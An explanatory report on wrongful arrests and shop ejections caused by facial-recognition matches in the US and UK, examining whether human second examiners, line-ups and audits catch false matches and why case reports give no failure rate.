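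She had only compared the same video with the same man's photograph, so her choice was another confirmation and added no corroboration, although it looked like an eyewitness identification. She may have been a second confirmer in the loose sense, since the police didn't tell her which face the software had returned, but she still made the same mistake.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when the department's policy already required a second examiner and a supervisor to review a match before a detective received it as a lead. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Police accused her of robbery and carjacking after a search returned an old police photograph of her and the victim picked her from a line-up. They held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

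The police chief at the time, James White, blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. If the reviewers followed the policy, they may well have thought Woodruff's face similar enough to be worth investigating. A blind examiner asked to meet the stricter standard of deciding whether the two photographs showed the same woman might have rejected the match. But the most obvious evidence in Woodruff's favour was her pregnancy, which a comparison of faces would not reveal. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. A detective who compared the video with Woodruff in person before arresting her could have noticed the difference.

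Williams sued the city, and they settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Police need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before holding such a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases back to 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

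The settlement focuses mainly on corroboration. The Woodruff case suggests this is because a department can add a second examiner and still treat a line-up as proof that the examiners were right.

### Line-ups built around a lookalike

In a photo line-up, police show a witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Picking the suspect normally counts as evidence, because a witness with no real memory of the culprit would more often pick a filler or nobody.

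This reasoning works when police have found the suspect through evidence unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a number plate, but it works poorly when they have found him by searching millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's. An innocent man returned by such a search will resemble the culprit, which gives the witness a good reason to pick him.

The fillers can make matters worse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out in a lawsuit quoted by Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that police choose fillers who look like the suspect, because they know the culprit's appearance only from the probe image and any description. Since the suspect resembles the culprit and the fillers were chosen only to resemble the suspect, the suspect may be the closest match in the line-up for a witness who remembers the culprit well.

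An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the culprit in 60 of 100 line-ups that include him. The witness picks an innocent suspect in 10 of 100 line-ups if the police found him without a face search, but in 40 of 100 if he is a lookalike from a face search.

| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | How many times likelier if guilty |
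|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his face | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

In the earlier search, 19 people shared the same high score, so each had odds of 1 to 18 of being the wanted person. With the line-up weight in the first row, picking one of them would change that person's odds to 6 to 18, a 25 per cent chance. With the weight in the second row, the odds would be 1.5 to 18, or about 8 per cent. A detective who gave the line-up its usual weight would therefore overestimate the chance of guilt about threefold, and even a 25 per cent chance would be a weak reason for an arrest.

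In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, and later learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial-recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. According to Reason, the only other investigative step anyone has identified was a photo line-up, which police showed to the buyer and his brother.

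Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police in North Carolina held him for 33 days before sending him to Florida, where he spent another 53 days in jail. Prosecutors then dropped the charges. Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the 86 days he was held.

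The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says facial recognition is one tool among many, and that it is wrong to assume it was the deciding factor in the arrest. But if the line-up was the deciding factor, the software still influenced the arrest by supplying the face for the line-up. Showing the line-up to a second witness would not have solved this, because if both men picked Richardson, they may have noticed the same resemblance.

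A blind second examiner might have prevented the arrest, depending on how closely Richardson resembled the seller. Calling his employer to check his time cards would have been a better safeguard, because it did not depend on anyone's skill at comparing faces.

The same sheriff's office had run the search that led to the arrest of Robert Dillon in August 2024. Police in Jacksonville Beach, a separate city nearby, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An investigator at the sheriff's office searched with photographs of grainy surveillance footage, and the software returned Dillon, who lived and worked 300 miles away. Jacksonville Beach police arrested and charged him, and the ACLU has sued the city on his behalf.

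Sheriff T.K. Waters told a local broadcaster that if anyone offered him a facial-recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which maintains the database, responded similarly to the lawsuit. The office blames "a people problem" and says that results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

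In Dillon's case, one agency maintained the database, another ran the search and a third made the arrest. Each agency in such an arrangement can assume that another has done the real check, so there may be fewer checks than there appear to be. People sometimes relax in a similar way when they share a monitoring task with a partner. A blind examiner allowed to answer "cannot tell" would have had good reason to do so, because the footage was grainy.

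### A correct face and an innocent man

In another Jacksonville case, the match was correct, but the man arrested hadn't sent the photographs. A sex offender named Richard Steven Cook copied two photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them through a dating app to an undercover police officer he thought was a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office searched with the photographs, found the man they showed, and arrested him.

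He was a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager with two children, one of them a baby. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

The software had found the right face. Even if ten blind confirmers had compared the pictures correctly, their agreement would have made the case against him look stronger. Only evidence about who controlled the account, such as login records or the phone used for it, could have shown that he had not sent the messages. The case against Richardson may have had a similar flaw. A report cited by Biometric Update says the sheriff's office compared the surveillance footage with a false identity card used in the sale, but does not say whose face was on the card.

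Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles from her home. After a facial-recognition search suggested her name, a detective compared the security images with her driving licence and social media photographs and concluded that she was the woman in them. Checking both the licence and the social media photographs could not correct the mistake, because they showed the same lookalike. The mistake was corrected by bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

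Biometric Update lists a warrant for a Tennessee woman alongside the Jacksonville arrests as an example of police acting on a match without further investigation. A blind second examiner might have rejected the match, but her release depended on somebody checking records that investigators could have requested before they sought the warrant.

### When officers looked and agreed

Police sometimes answer criticism of a wrongful arrest by saying that an officer checked the match. Alvi Choudhury's case shows the limits of that safeguard. According to *Automated facial recognition software*, a statement from his barristers' chambers, Doughty Street, officers arrested him on 8 January 2026 for a burglary that took place 100 miles from where he was at the time. Police held him for about nine hours.

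Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection law, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Equality Act. His lawyers say the software's mistake prompted the arrest. The force says the arrest followed the investigating officer's own visual assessment that Choudhury matched the man in the footage, and it denies racial profiling.

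The software returned Choudhury's picture, and an officer then compared the faces and agreed that they matched. A critic can say the software caused the arrest, because police would not otherwise have considered a man in another part of the country, while the force can say an officer made the decision. Both accounts can be true. But the officer's agreement does little to excuse the mistake, since his check was meant to catch errors like this one.

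If a database operator had already confirmed the match before the investigating officer looked, the officer made the second confirmation knowing the result of the first. An examiner who did not know that result would at least not have been influenced by it. Whether that would have been enough to catch the error depends on how alike the two men look, which may eventually become clear through the legal claim. Evidence of where Choudhury was that day would have helped either way.

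As of November 2025, shortly before the arrest, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police chiefs' documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, although nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design" (quoted in Gould, 2026, *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*).

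Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after live facial-recognition software matched him to a watch-list image of his brother. He says officers kept him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identification.

Brothers, like the sisters in NIST's test, can look alike enough for software to match them wrongly. Two operators comparing Thompson with a picture of his brother might both have answered "same", even on separate screens, so a blind second confirmer offers less protection here than in a case of careless checking. An officer at the scene had better evidence, because a first name, a date of birth or a fingerprint can distinguish brothers who look alike. Using that evidence promptly could have shortened the stop, though it would not have prevented it.

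Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy, but the High Court rejected their claim in April 2026. The case was mainly about whether the policy sufficiently limits officers' discretion over where they use the cameras and whom they put on a watch list. The ruling lets the force continue under its policy but does not establish that human checks reliably catch false matches.

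### False alerts in shops

Shop staff don't arrest people, but they can search a customer's bag, call the police or tell the customer to leave in front of the neighbours. They also usually have less training and time than a police examiner.

The largest documented failure was at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had put tens of thousands of people on its watch list, often using poor pictures from security cameras or employees' phones, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of friends and relatives, or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

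A single watch-list entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. One person could not have visited so many shops in that time, so anyone who looked at the alerts together could have seen that most were wrong without comparing the faces. But the employee in each shop saw only one alert and one customer.

A blind second confirmer in every shop would have caught some of these mistakes, but at considerable cost, and the bad picture would have kept setting off alerts. Removing the entry after its first few impossible alerts would have prevented far more. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before using it or to monitor false matches afterwards. The company therefore had little chance of discovering that its human checks were failing.

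Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that bans it for five years from using facial recognition for security. The company rejected the FTC's allegations about the technology, and said they concerned a pilot programme, run in a limited number of shops, that it had ended more than three years earlier.

Several UK shops use Facewatch, a company that runs a watch list for retailers. The people its system has misidentified include a customer known publicly as Sara. In 2024 staff at a Home Bargains shop in Manchester accused her of theft, searched her bag and told her to leave. Because many retailers share the watch list, she also faced a ban from other shops that used it. Facewatch later acknowledged the error. A blind second confirmer might have helped, since the mistake was in the match itself.

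At a Sainsbury's in south London in early 2026, staff told Warren Rajah to leave after the facial-recognition system raised an alert. Rajah was not on Facewatch's list. Sainsbury's said that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong person. On that account, a second person confirming the match at a desk would not have caught the error, because it happened later, on the shop floor. The person who approached Rajah needed to compare his actual face with the picture from the alert.

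Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on its list. A misidentified customer may have to do this much to prove that someone else made the mistake.

In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area made Danielle Horan leave because a shop had listed her for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. The system recognised her correctly both times, so better face matching could not have helped her, as with the man whose Facebook photographs Cook had used. Somebody needed to check the accusation before adding her to the watch list, and New Zealand's rule requiring two people for each new entry would be useful here.

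### What the UK inspection found

These cases became public because someone complained, sued or spoke to a reporter. Inspections can also find failures that nobody has complained about. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026) reports on an inspection of retrospective searches, which found that the technology can be valuable but that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match.

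The inspection report calls a match "intelligence rather than evidence", meaning that it tells police where to look but doesn't prove what they will find. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as saying that some investigators did not know this, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Experienced investigators generally understood the limits.

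This matters more because, Biometric Update reports from the inspection, less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches. Matches therefore tend to go to people who are less likely to know how reliable they are. The same group also does the second check in the national database's procedure.

Problems also arose before anyone compared the faces. Inspectors found that some users had uploaded blurred probe images or pictures containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. A second confirmer could refuse to judge a blurred face, but if the picture contained several people, the software may have searched for a bystander, and a confirmer shown only the cropped face could not tell.

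Big Brother Watch puts the findings more strongly. It says some officers treated the score as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries, but it does not mention that the inspectorate found only a small number of cases of over-reliance.

At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure.

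The 779 respondents were only 13 per cent of eligible users, so the true shares across all users could be higher or lower. People interested in the technology may have been more likely to reply, in which case the rest may know less. The survey also measured only knowledge, which may not match behaviour. For example, an officer who answers correctly may still skip checking a suspect's alibi when he is busy.

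Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their retrospective search records, which could reveal such behaviour. LBC reports how the 43 forces in England and Wales did:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1 per cent | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

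Only 12 forces could show that they had done at least the required amount. Some of the 22 may have carried out audits without reporting them properly, but then nobody outside the force could learn from the results. At the current rate of more than 300,000 search requests a year, a complete audit would cover about 3,000 records. If auditors compared the faces again without knowing the original decision, they could usefully estimate how often operators and investigators make mistakes. The published figures do not show whether any of the 12 forces did this.

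HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, including clearer national standards, closer supervision and better training for investigators. Training investigators to corroborate a match is more promising than a short course in comparing faces, because it only has to teach them a rule. Supervisors will still have to enforce that rule when a match looks convincing.

The data-protection regulator, the ICO, looked separately at five police forces. *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, reports good practice in some areas but inconsistent compliance overall. Forces generally had a documented lawful basis for using facial recognition and took care to limit the data they used in live searches. The audit of the Metropolitan Police was still to come.

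The forces fully accepted 93 of the ICO's 107 recommendations and partly accepted the other 14, according to Biometric Update. Greater Manchester Police received a "limited" assurance rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. West Yorkshire Police received a higher rating, "reasonable", for retrospective searches, and both forces received that rating for live searches.

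The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations, but they did not test operators on difficult faces. A good rating therefore does not mean that a force's operators are good at rejecting false matches. Missing policies are still a serious weakness, because a second person can hardly have the authority to stop an arrest if no one has said whose job that is.

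### Why the cases give no failure rate

The ACLU has counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police arrested after bad facial-recognition results since 2019. This is not enough to conclude that human confirmation fails all the time, or that it almost never fails because 15 is a small fraction of all searches.

Newspaper reports of wrongful arrests do not show how often confirmation fails, because the failure rate depends on how many false matches operators saw as well as how many they confirmed. Suppose two police forces each make ten wrongful arrests. If operators in the first force saw 20 false matches and rejected ten, they wrongly confirmed half of them. If operators in the second saw 2,000 and rejected 1,990, they wrongly confirmed 0.5 per cent.

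Rejected matches are seldom reported. When an operator decides that a candidate is the wrong person and closes the file, there is no suspect to complain and no lawyer to publicise the case. Some of London's early trials and the South Wales review of rejected alerts are exceptions. New Zealand's trial is nearly another, since its records show that staff confirmed 1,208 alerts and left 534 unconfirmed. But they don't show how many of those 534 were false matches, how many were true matches that staff wrongly rejected or couldn't confirm in time, or whether the first or the second person objected.

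Some wrongful confirmations are also missing from the public record. A person whom police question briefly and release may never learn that a face search prompted the visit. Even after an arrest, officers may mention only the line-up that followed the search. In most known cases, the person had a strong alibi and found a lawyer or reporter willing to pursue it. People without time cards or bank records from the right day may have found it harder to prove the match false.

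These cases can't show how many mistakes a blind second confirmer would prevent, because they were selected for the failure of every check. They probably include more close lookalikes and more careless investigations than false matches in general. A second confirmer might do better on the ordinary errors that never make the news. Police forces could test this by having a second person judge a random sample of old cases blind, including those in which the first operator rejected the match.
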